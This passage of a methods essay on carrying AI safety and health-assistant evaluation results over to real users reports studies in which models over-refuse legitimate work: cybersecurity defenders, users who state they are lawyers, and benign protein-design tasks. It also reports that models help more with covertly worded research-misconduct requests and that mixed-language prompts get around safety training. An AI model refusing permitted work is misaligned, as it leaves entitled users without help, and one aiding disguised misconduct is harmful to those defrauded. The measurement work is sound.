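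Prompts written for one region show how a model performs there, but they are a poor basis for comparing languages. *IndicSafe* (2026) judged 18.7% of ten models' answers unsafe across 12 South Asian languages and counted another 18.4% as refusals. Its prompts are about South Asian life, so any difference between these figures and an English benchmark's results could come from the subject as well as the language.

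Zhang and colleagues go further and use a statistical model to divide a gap between the AI model, the language and the individual prompt:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here θ is how robust the AI model is in general, and δ is how much that changes in the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the difficulty of the language as a whole is γ, and τ is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and τ are zero, so if α = 1 and θ − β = 3, the failure rate is 4.7%. In a language with γ = 0.5, and δ and τ still zero, the rate rises to 7.6%. Adding τ = 2 raises it to 38%. A large τ suggests a problem with one prompt, rather than with the whole language as a large γ would. Zhang and colleagues found that translation quality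 explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although some of the most extreme values came from serious mistranslations.

### Graders that work worse in some languages

Vij and colleagues compared a model judge's verdicts with those of human graders. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Farsi, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean, and on at most 5% in each of the other four languages. They usually disagreed when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge often accepted.

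A disagreement of 18.9% does not mean that the failure rate is wrong by 18.9 points. It could be wrong by that much if every mistake ran in the same direction, or exactly right if the judge missed as many failures as it invented. The developer therefore needs two numbers for each language: the share of real failures that the judge catches, s, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags, a. The recorded rate is then s × true rate + a × (1 − true rate), which rearranges to

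true rate = (recorded rate − a) / (s − a)

Suppose a model fails 6% of the time in both English and Japanese, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers in both. The judge flags 95% of the English failures but only 50% of the Japanese ones. The recorded failure rates are then 7.6% for English and 4.9% for Japanese, so the model looks safer in Japanese. The formula recovers 6% for both. However, estimating s takes many human verdicts. A sample of 500 Japanese answers would contain only about 30 failures, and an estimate of 50% from 30 cases has a margin of error of about 18 points.

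A judge chosen for its results in English can agree less with human graders in another language. Lee and colleagues measured this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.80 on the original English prompts and 0.65 on their Korean translations. The team chose a panel of three judges, one of them from the Korean company Naver, because it agreed reasonably well with human graders on all four versions of the prompts.

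Even with perfect grading, a model can have a low failure rate in a language because it lacks the ability to produce the harmful output. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* left copyright prompts out of its totals because the small Llama model reproduced English song lyrics on request but could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics. The model's low rate of copyright failures in Yoruba was accurate, but a developer should not expect it to last once a new version writes better Yoruba. Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok's better results outside English had the same cause. Only 2.2% of its answers showed that it had failed to understand the prompt, and correcting for them left English 6 to 9 points worse than every low-resource language.

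### Reweighting a test that was only in English

Suppose the health assistant's developer tests it in English with users in Britain and Kenya, and finds failure rates of 3% and 4%, respectively. In the target population, 40% of conversations come from Britain and 60% from Kenya. Weighting by country gives an overall failure rate of 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 4% = 3.6%.

But half of the Kenyan conversations in the target are in Swahili, and 10% of those fail. Kenya's failure rate is therefore 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 10% = 7%, and the overall rate is 0.4 × 3% + 0.6 × 7% = 5.4%. The developer adjusted for country but still forecast a rate a third too low, because the 4% covers only Kenyans who write in English. Weighting by language as well would not help, because the test violates the overlap condition: it contains no Swahili conversations to weight.

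The developer could translate the Kenyan users' questions into Swahili and test the model on them. If 8% fail, the forecast rises to 4.8%. The remaining 0.6 points arise because people who write in Swahili also ask about different things, which the developer could learn only from their own questions.

An AI's failure rate in one foreign language is an unreliable guide to its failure rate in another. *LAG-MMLU* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1 on translated exam questions, and it answered 92.8% correctly in English, 88.8% in Latvian and 70.8% in Giriama, a language of coastal Kenya. A developer who had tested only English and Latvian would have expected an error rate of perhaps 11% in Giriama, but the actual rate was 29%.

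Zhang and colleagues tested their statistical model on a language they had withheld from it. Its predictions had an AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.940 when it had data on every language. Such predictions help a developer choose which answers to check first. The AUC doesn't establish the failure rate in that language, because it measures only how well the predictions rank the answers and would be the same if every predicted rate were half the true one.

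### Dialect, second-language English and stated education

Developers test dialects less often than languages. In the joint exercise, Canada's institute used the Hong Kong variety of Cantonese, for which machine translation needed heavy editing because it repeatedly produced Mandarin. On privacy and copyright prompts, the two models were as likely to do worse in Cantonese than in English as to do better.

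The Canadian graders judged the answers by the circumstances of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so some prompts no longer worked as tests. One prompt was about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. The same answer can be a failure in one country and acceptable in another. In the diagram, country has its own arrow to failure. Neither translation nor reweighting by language removes this difference, so each country needs its own scoring rule.

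Many bilingual people also mix languages within a message or write one language in another's script. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists both among the ways attackers get around safety training. A test that covers English and Hindi separately does not directly measure the failure rate on messages that combine them.

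The main evidence on people who write in English as a second language is *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), which tested models on the same questions while varying the described education, English proficiency and country of the person asking. Every model did worse for users described as having less education or weaker English, and worst for those with both. Claude also withheld information more often from less educated users. The gap for users from outside the United States was much smaller if they had more formal education.

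Having little schooling and writing English as a second language compound each other's effect on the error rate, so a developer needs to know how often the two traits occur together. Suppose the error rate is 10% for people with neither trait, 12% for people with one and 20% for people with both. In each of two populations, half of the people have little schooling and half write English as a second language. In the first, the traits are unrelated, so a quarter of the people have both and the error rate is 13.5%. In the second, the traits always occur together, and the error rate is 15%. Separate figures for the share of people with each trait would be the same for both populations.

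The study's models date from 2024, so the size of the effect may be different today. The study also measured how models respond when told a user's English proficiency, which few people mention to an assistant. Proficiency shows in spelling, grammar and choice of words, which can make a model misinterpret the question as well as treat the user differently. A test of this would ask the same question in fluent English and in the wording of real learners, without describing the user in either version.

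## Why do the same model errors harm some users more than others?

Language and expertise can change the failure rate, but two groups with the same failure rate can still face different risks. Suppose the health assistant serves specialists and lay users, and gives a wrong answer in 2% of its conversations with each group. If specialists catch 90% of the errors, 0.2% of their conversations contain an uncaught error. If lay users catch 30%, 1.4% of their conversations do, which is seven times the rate for specialists.

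A developer who carried only the failure rate from the panel to the public would forecast no change, because the rate is 2% for everyone. But the rate of uncaught errors would more than double, from 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 1.4% = 0.44% on the panel to 0.3 × 0.2% + 0.7 × 1.4% = 1.04% among the public. In this example, expertise is an effect modifier for uncaught errors but not for errors overall.

### From an error to harm

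An uncaught error does no damage until someone acts on it, and often not even then. The harm rate is the share of interactions that end in actual damage to someone. For any one group of users, it is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(harm) = P(error) × P(missed | error) × P(acted on | missed error) × P(damage | missed error, acted on)

Suppose users in both groups act on half of the errors they miss, and one in ten of those actions causes damage. With a 2% error rate, the harm rate is then 2% × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.07% for lay users, who miss 70% of errors, and 2% × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.01% for specialists, who miss 10%. These rates exclude smaller harms, such as the time a specialist spends correcting an answer.

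A user's risk of harm depends first on what they tell the assistant, because that affects how often it errs. Suppose lay users give a full account in 75% of their conversations, where the assistant errs 1% of the time, and leave out something important in the other 25%, where it errs 5% of the time. Their failure rate is 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%. A test that always supplied the full account would measure a failure rate of 1%.

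A model's errors can also depend on what users say about themselves. In the alprazolam case from Gringras's *IatroBench*, a model refused to give a patient what it gave a doctor. *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) reports a milder effect in newer models. Across 720 answers to medical questions, the user's stated role affected how well Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 retrieved the studies that expert reviewers had chosen.

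Each factor in the formula is conditional on the ones before it, so general figures about users are a poor substitute. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that among 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, about 19% cross-checked it and 48% followed the advice. If checking and following were unrelated, 39% (81% × 48%) would have followed advice they had not checked. The share would be 29% if everyone who checked also followed the advice, and 48% if nobody who checked did. The formula also needs these shares for wrong advice in particular, but the survey covers advice of every quality.

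### What lay people did with a chatbot's advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured most of this chain in one experiment. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios of illness at home, from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. For each, they agreed on the right course of action on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person in each situation should consider.

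The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. Participants imagined that a scenario was happening to them, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered.

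When the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. They did so much less often when participants described the problem:

| Model | Named a relevant condition from the full text | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

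The participants themselves named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, whichever model they used. On average, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points from the full text to the conversation, and by at least another 34 from the conversation to the participant's answer.

Some of the first drop occurred because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 opened with only part of the relevant information. In 7 of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The chatbot suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

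Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the possible answers. The models also made mistakes of their own. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The second drop came after the model had already given a correct suggestion. At most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition went on to name one. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, and 38.7% of those were correct, which is only slightly better than the 34.0% expected from choosing at random among the model's suggestions.

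The control group did better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the people who used a model. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action, and about 43% of all participants chose correctly. Both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The comparison matters because people who don't use a chatbot also make mistakes. The harm an assistant causes is the harm rate if everyone used it minus the harm rate if everyone used their usual sources, so it can be zero even if the assistant makes many errors.

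The experiment ended when participants stated their choice. None of them was ill, so the experiment could not show how often a wrong choice causes harm, or how people decide when they are in pain and frightened.

### Why exams and simulated patients missed the problem

Bean and colleagues tried to predict these results with two cheaper tests. For one, they matched each scenario with questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, using 236 questions in all. A model's score on a scenario's questions was largely unrelated to how well participants did on that scenario with the same model. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants using it scored below 20% on the scenario.

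The researchers also replaced the participants with GPT-4o, telling it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and to use plain language. These simulated patients did much better than the human participants, choosing the right course of action 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time.

Even a test that is too easy can be useful if it ranks cases correctly. Bean and colleagues fitted a line relating the simulated scores for each scenario to the human ones. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points easier for simulated patients was also 10 points easier for people. For choosing a course of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33. For naming conditions, they were between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation was no use for predicting which scenarios people would find hard.

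The simulated patients were also too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. One model playing every patient can't reproduce the variety in what hundreds of people leave out, misread or disbelieve. A selection diagram for the simulation would need an S node at the prompt and another at the user's decision.

### Newer systems and better interviews

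Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users will benefit. The closest later studies changed both the model and the study design, so they test parts of the chain but do not repeat the experiment.

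One change is to have the system ask the questions, as a doctor does. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to one of five versions of an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis, and their accuracy averaged about 28% higher. An answer counted as accurate if the agent's five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a clinician.

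This is good evidence that a system can recover some of what lay people leave out. The study scored the agent's list and not the participant's decision, so it doesn't show that lay people can use the result. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, the larger loss occurred after the model had answered.

Breda and colleagues also tried to carry their result to another population. The agent's accuracy was 77.7% among the Fitbit users and 72.6% in a panel drawn from the general US population, which they take as a sign that it generalizes. But the failure rate rose from 22.3% to 27.4%, so failures were nearly a quarter more common in the panel. The two groups had very different mixes of illness, and the overall rates can't show how much of the increase came from that difference and how much from a change in the failure rate for each illness.

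*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Rittner and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE with 100 patients who had booked urgent care appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Each patient then saw a clinician, who could catch an error, and the study had no comparison group. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a chatbot would serve someone who uses it to decide whether to see a clinician at all.

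A patient who gets a wrong first answer from a model is more likely to get a follow-up that fails to correct it. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested five models on real exchanges between patients and physicians from an online forum. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 16.2 points lower by the second. Across the five models, one wrong answer made another later in the conversation 1.9 to 6.1 times as likely.

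### Who notices an error?

To measure how often users catch errors, an evaluator needs experts to mark the errors and a record of what each user did about them. Asking users to rate the answers is much cheaper but probably measures something else.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same answers from three chatbots. The physicians' ratings of accuracy, completeness and potential harm differed clearly between the chatbots, while the lay people rated all three favourably. Lay people also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them as more accurate and complete. Ten lay raters is a small group, but a larger study had a similar result. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026), 802 US adults used a chatbot to prepare for medical appointments, and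 their ratings had no significant correlation with clinicians' ratings. A developer who relies on users' ratings would probably learn little about which answers were wrong.

Specialists have more knowledge to check a model's answer against. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists received the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from the language model AMIE and one without. Subspecialists who did not know which assessments were assisted found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted ones and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

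The cardiologists reported a clinically significant hallucination in 6.5% of cases. In one, AMIE described an abnormality of the heart muscle that appeared nowhere in the imaging report, and withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists overseeing the system identify most hallucinations. The drop in errors supports the value of oversight, but the study doesn't report what share of hallucinations the cardiologists caught. The 6.5% figure includes only those they noticed.

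Medical students fall between lay people and specialists, and two randomized trials with them gave different results. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, access to a model improved neither speed nor accuracy in simulated emergencies. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with a model chose a wrong answer, while teams without one generally did better.

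Both results make sense if students mostly accept the model's output, as the trauma teams often did. The students' accuracy then depends on whether the model is right about each case. Students who accept everything also make the same mistakes as each other, whereas students working without a model make different ones.

### Better-rated care and similar outcomes in Kenya

Few studies trace the effects of a model's output as far as the patient. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) did so at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi that belong to one company, Penda Health. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and treat most patients there without a doctor, typed their notes into an electronic record. For half of them, chosen at random, GPT-4o reviewed the notes and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.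 NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about the baby's heart rate led the clinical officer to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. A parent who got the same alert at home would have had no stethoscope and no training in what to listen for.

An expert panel reviewed the records of 2,000 visits. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and those of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, a transfer to emergency care, a harmful prescription or a death. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not.

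The adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favours the tool, although the unadjusted percentages favour the control group. The 95% confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so the result could be due to chance.

The two comparisons probably point in different directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, and one clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 8.6% of the control group's. The adjusted ratio accounts for the clinic and the clinician.

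Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tool cuts treatment failure from 1% to 0.8% at an easy clinic and from 4% to 3.2% at a hard one. If 75% of the control group but only 40% of the tool group attend the easy clinic, the overall failure rate is 1.75% without the tool and 2.24% with it. The tool looks harmful overall even though it helps at both clinics. In the real trial, the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, though each estimate was very uncertain.

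Clinicians also didn't follow much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts, the most serious kind, and judged the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision to follow or disregard it clinically justified in only 28.4%.

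Good advice helps a patient only if the clinician acts on it, so letting clinicians ignore the tool deprives patients of some of its benefits as well as protecting them from its errors.

### Error rates as surrogate endpoints

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about, usually because it is quicker or easier to observe. Drug trials often measure blood pressure instead of strokes, which are rare and take years to occur. An AI system's failure rate is a surrogate for harm, and so is an expert's rating of a clinician's notes.

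*AI Consult*, the tool in the Kenyan trial, had already done well on a surrogate for patient outcomes, the number of errors clinicians made. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in the same network. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penda Health and OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, ran the study together.

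Korom and colleagues report that the tool averted about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Combined with the relative reductions, these figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in roughly a third of the visits without the tool and a treatment error in more than half. Yet when patients were called after their visits, only about 4% said they were not feeling better. Most of the errors reviewers counted therefore hadn't left the patient feeling unwell by the time of the call.

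The same figures suggest that the expected benefit in the trial was small. If treatment errors caused every treatment failure, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, 13% fewer errors would mean 13% fewer failures, or about 2.6 fewer per 1,000 patients at a baseline of 2%. Agweyu and colleagues had designed their trial to detect a fall of ten per 1,000. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. This result makes a large benefit unlikely, but it does not distinguish a small benefit from none. The researchers note that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

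The trial's outcome could also miss harm that takes longer than 14 days to appear. A missed diagnosis of high blood pressure, for example, would rarely cause trouble that soon. Deaths and hospital admissions are clearer outcomes, but there were only 33 among more than 9,000 patients.

A surrogate's result can also depend on who measures it. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits in the earlier study, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, while the physicians had found 13%.

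*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, is similarly cautious about a study of self-diagnosis with ChatGPT. Expert and non-expert evaluators both judged only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers correct. Because nobody measured how many people got a wrong diagnosis or delayed treatment as a result, the review treats the study as evidence that the output could mislead people, not as evidence of clinical harm.

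### Multiplying rates from separate studies

Reynolds explains how multiplying a benchmark's failure rate by the share of errors that reviewers missed in another study can produce a wrong forecast, even if both figures are accurate. A developer who cannot afford a trial may be tempted to forecast this way.

The two studies may count different errors. In Reynolds's example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in another system's research memos. Suppose that second system also omits an important court ruling from 20% of its memos, and the lawyers' procedure doesn't include a search for missing rulings. Both findings are still true, but one reviewed memo in five is seriously defective.

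With health assistants, too, the rate at which users catch invented facts doesn't apply to missing warnings, which may be harder to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.

Another danger remains even when both studies use the same systems, documents and definition of an error. With B for a system's benchmark score, D for the quality of a draft and Z for the quality after review, Reynolds writes the forecast as

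P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

The studies supply P(D | B) and P(Z | D), but the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance of each final outcome given both the draft and the score. The developer can use P(Z | D) instead if the score doesn't help predict the result of review once the quality of the draft is known. This condition fails if high-scoring systems make errors that are harder to spot.

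To put invented numbers on this, suppose reviewers catch 90% of invented citations and 20% of omissions. Two systems each write 1,000 memos:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 90 | 10 |
| Omitted rulings | 10 | 30 |
| Errors before review | 100 | 40 |
| Errors left after review | 17 | 25 |
| Forecast from the average catch rate | 30 | 12 |

Across both systems, reviewers catch 98 of the 140 errors, or 70%. Applying that average to each system predicts that review will leave 12 errors from the newer system and 30 from the older one. It actually leaves 25 and 17. The final work is worse with the newer system, even though its failure rate is lower. The average catch rate hides this because the type of error is an effect modifier for review, meaning that reviewers catch some types of error more often than others.

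One remedy is to record errors by type and measure the catch rate for each. Another is to sample the final work and count the remaining defects. Reynolds calls this replacement because direct evidence from the target takes the place of the chain. The Kenyan trial did this for one network of clinics. Its result does not depend on any assumption about how a benchmark score relates to clinicians' decisions, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that it may not hold in rural or public clinics.

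### When expertise raises the harm rate

Expertise usually makes users less likely to miss an error, but it can make them more able to act on one. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong dose for an injectable drug in 2% of conversations about it, for specialists and lay users alike. As before, specialists miss 10% of the errors and lay users miss 70%. Specialists have the drug at hand and know how to inject it, so they act on 90% of the errors they miss. Most lay users can't obtain the drug, so they act on only 5%.

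A wrong injection occurs in 2% × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18% of conversations with specialists and 2% × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.07% of conversations with lay users. The specialists' rate is about two and a half times as high, even though they catch far more of the errors. If the injections are equally dangerous, the harm rates differ by the same factor.

Outside medicine, too, an engineer with access to a company's servers can run a faulty command that deletes the company's records, while a beginner who gets the same command has no such servers to run it on. The error also often harms someone other than the user. A doctor's mistake harms the patient, and the doctor may repeat it with several patients before anyone notices. A harm rate that counts only conversations would miss these differences in how much damage an error does.

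Whether lay users or specialists face more risk depends on the task. For advice that anyone can follow, such as whether to go to hospital, lay users are probably at greater risk because they miss more errors. For advice that takes training, equipment or permission to carry out, the risk may be higher among specialists. Skill can also make a user who intends harm more dangerous, but in that case the model's failure is helping at all, and the user has no reason to correct it.

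## What if a failure depends on the user's intent, which nobody can see?

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to fix a program or from someone who wants to break into it. Engineers call such requests dual-use. A list of weak points is a good answer for the programmer, but giving it to the intruder is a misuse failure, meaning that the system helps a user who intends harm. Declining is the right response to the intruder, but declining the programmer's request is a refusal failure, meaning that the system refuses a user whose purpose is legitimate.

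A grader can tell that a recommended dose is wrong without knowing who asked about it, but has to know the user's purpose to judge whether an answer to a dual-use request is a failure. Intent is therefore part of the scoring rule. It is also an effect modifier, because people with different aims write different prompts and so get different answers. In a causal diagram, these two roles appear as an arrow from intent directly to failure and another from intent to the prompt.

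For the health assistant, it was enough to score answers to a sample of real prompts, without data on users' traits. That doesn't work here because intent has an arrow to failure. If the share of users who intend harm differs between two populations, the path S → intent → failure stays open even when the developer has every prompt word for word.

Whether an answer counts as a failure can also depend on other hidden traits of the user. In *Safe for Whom* (2025), graders who knew a user's circumstances rated the same answers as less safe than did graders who didn't, especially when the user was highly vulnerable. Including a realistic amount of that information in the prompt made the answers slightly safer for those users but did not close the gap.

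### What the logs leave open

Suppose a security assistant receives a million dual-use requests, answers 900,000 and refuses 100,000. Suppose also that the company somehow knows that 0.1% of the requests come from people who intend harm. With c for the share of requests that the assistant answers,

90% = 0.1% × c(malicious) + 99.9% × c(legitimate)

This is one equation with two unknowns, and two extreme cases both satisfy it:

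| | No malicious request answered | Every malicious request answered |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests answered | 0 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Legitimate requests answered | 900,000 of 999,000 | 899,000 of 999,000 |
| Compliance with legitimate requests | 90.09% | 89.99% |
| Total answered | 900,000 | 900,000 |

The company would see the same totals in both cases, and a log ten times as long would not help. It knows its refusal failure rate to within a tenth of a percentage point (9.91% to 10.01%) because nearly all its users are legitimate, but its misuse failure rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

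Adding the two kinds of failure together hides how the assistant treats malicious users. The overall failure rate is 9.9% in the first case and 10.1% in the second, although the assistant helps none of the malicious users in one and all of them in the other. A report should therefore give a separate rate for each kind of failure.

The log also contains the wording of each request, which might seem to settle the matter. If the model sees only the prompt, it treats two people who send the same prompt alike, whatever they intend. With w for a type of prompt,

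c(malicious) = Σ_w c(w) × P(w | malicious)

The company's log shows c(w), the share of each type of request that the assistant answers, but not which types malicious people send. The assistant answers 90% of their requests if they send the same mix as everyone else, and none if they send only types that it always refuses. The 1,000 malicious requests could all be among the 100,000 refusals or all among the 900,000 answers. To narrow the range, the company needs labelled cases or an assumption, as it would for any unmeasured trait.

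### Stated intent and actual intent

Benchmark designers can avoid the problem by stating the requester's intent in the prompt. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, with the same subject and a similar level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. If a model answers the three versions differently, the stated purpose is the most likely reason.

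This design can test whether a model takes account of what a user reveals. However, stated intent is an unreliable proxy for actual intent, because people who mean harm have a reason to leave it out. Someone who plans a fraud and asks in neutral words is sending the dual-use version, so the model's response to the malicious version is weak evidence of what that person would get. The response to a neutral request can also change with its wording. Across 20 models, all five wordings of a dual-use request got safe answers in 53% of cases and unsafe answers in 21%. In the other 25%, the outcome depended on the wording. Uppaal and colleagues also caution that the prompts, which a language model wrote, may not fully reflect what real users ask.

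*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tests requests for help with research misconduct, such as fabricating data, in 270 scenarios, each worded at four levels from most overt to most covert. Sixteen models refused 79.4% of the most overt requests, 55.5% and 45.4% at the two middle levels, and 28.3% of the most covert. The misuse failure rate therefore rises from 20.6% to 71.7% while the underlying misconduct stays the same.

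A developer who tested only the most overt wording would report a failure rate of 20.6%. If 10% of real requesters asked that openly and the other 90% used the most covert wording, the rate would be 0.1 × 20.6% + 0.9 × 71.7% = 66.6%. This is the same reweighting as for expertise, but nobody knows the weights. A company can expect mostly honest answers when it asks users whether they work in medicine, but not when it asks how openly they state a plan to commit fraud.

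*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes a more controlled test, in which researchers edited one feature of a misconduct request at a time and sent both versions to the same eight models. Stating the requester's motive raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63%, and stating the facts the requester wanted to conceal raised it from 49% to 65%, so someone who leaves out this information is more likely to get help.

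In a selection diagram, an S node points to the prompt, because people who intend harm word their requests differently in real use than in the benchmark. They may also change their wording after a refusal, which a fixed set of prompts cannot reproduce.

### Refusing people with good reasons

Wrongful refusals are easier to measure because an evaluator only needs a setting in which everyone's purpose is known to be legitimate. For *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) used a US college competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. They analysed 2,390 requests from the students to three models from 2024. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including those that got answers too vague to use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%.

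The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none about reading log files. A security team that mostly reads logs would therefore be refused far less often than the 12.2% rate, and a team that analyses malware far more often.

Models refused students who said they were authorized, for example by saying they were on the defending team, more often (21.8%) than students who did not (11.6%). The requests themselves could explain this gap if students mentioned their authorization only when a request sounded dangerous. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the statements from those requests, and the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. The statements thus account for about 8 points of the 10-point gap. Models may have learned to treat any claim of authorization as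 suspicious because false claims are a common way to try to get past safeguards.

Some newer models still show the pattern. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud et al., 2026) tested four small open models on harmless questions about subjects such as violence and crime. Refusal rates generally rose by a factor of 2 to 20 when a question began with a statement that the user was a defence lawyer or counsel to a national supreme court. The increase was statistically significant for three of the models, while the fourth, Qwen 3, almost never refused. Some models showed a similar effect on real documents. Llama 3.1 refused 18.8% of requests to extract information from English versions of Swiss court records, and 69.0% when the request mentioned the supreme court. Gemma 4 refused less than 1% either way.

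Context about the situation can work better than a claim about the user. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting around a rule. When the request required no dangerous knowledge, models helped 7.1% of the time if the rule was legitimate and 40.4% if it was unjust, absurd or otherwise illegitimate. The rule's legitimacy affected their responses, but they still withheld help in most of the cases where the study considered it justified. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64.3% of the cases where help was considered justified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 42.9%.

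Models differ even more in biology, where the possible harm is greater. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions. The benign version concerns a human protein, the borderline version a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict controls. Each model received all 141 prompts five times.

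| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, dual-use | Refused, all versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.4% |

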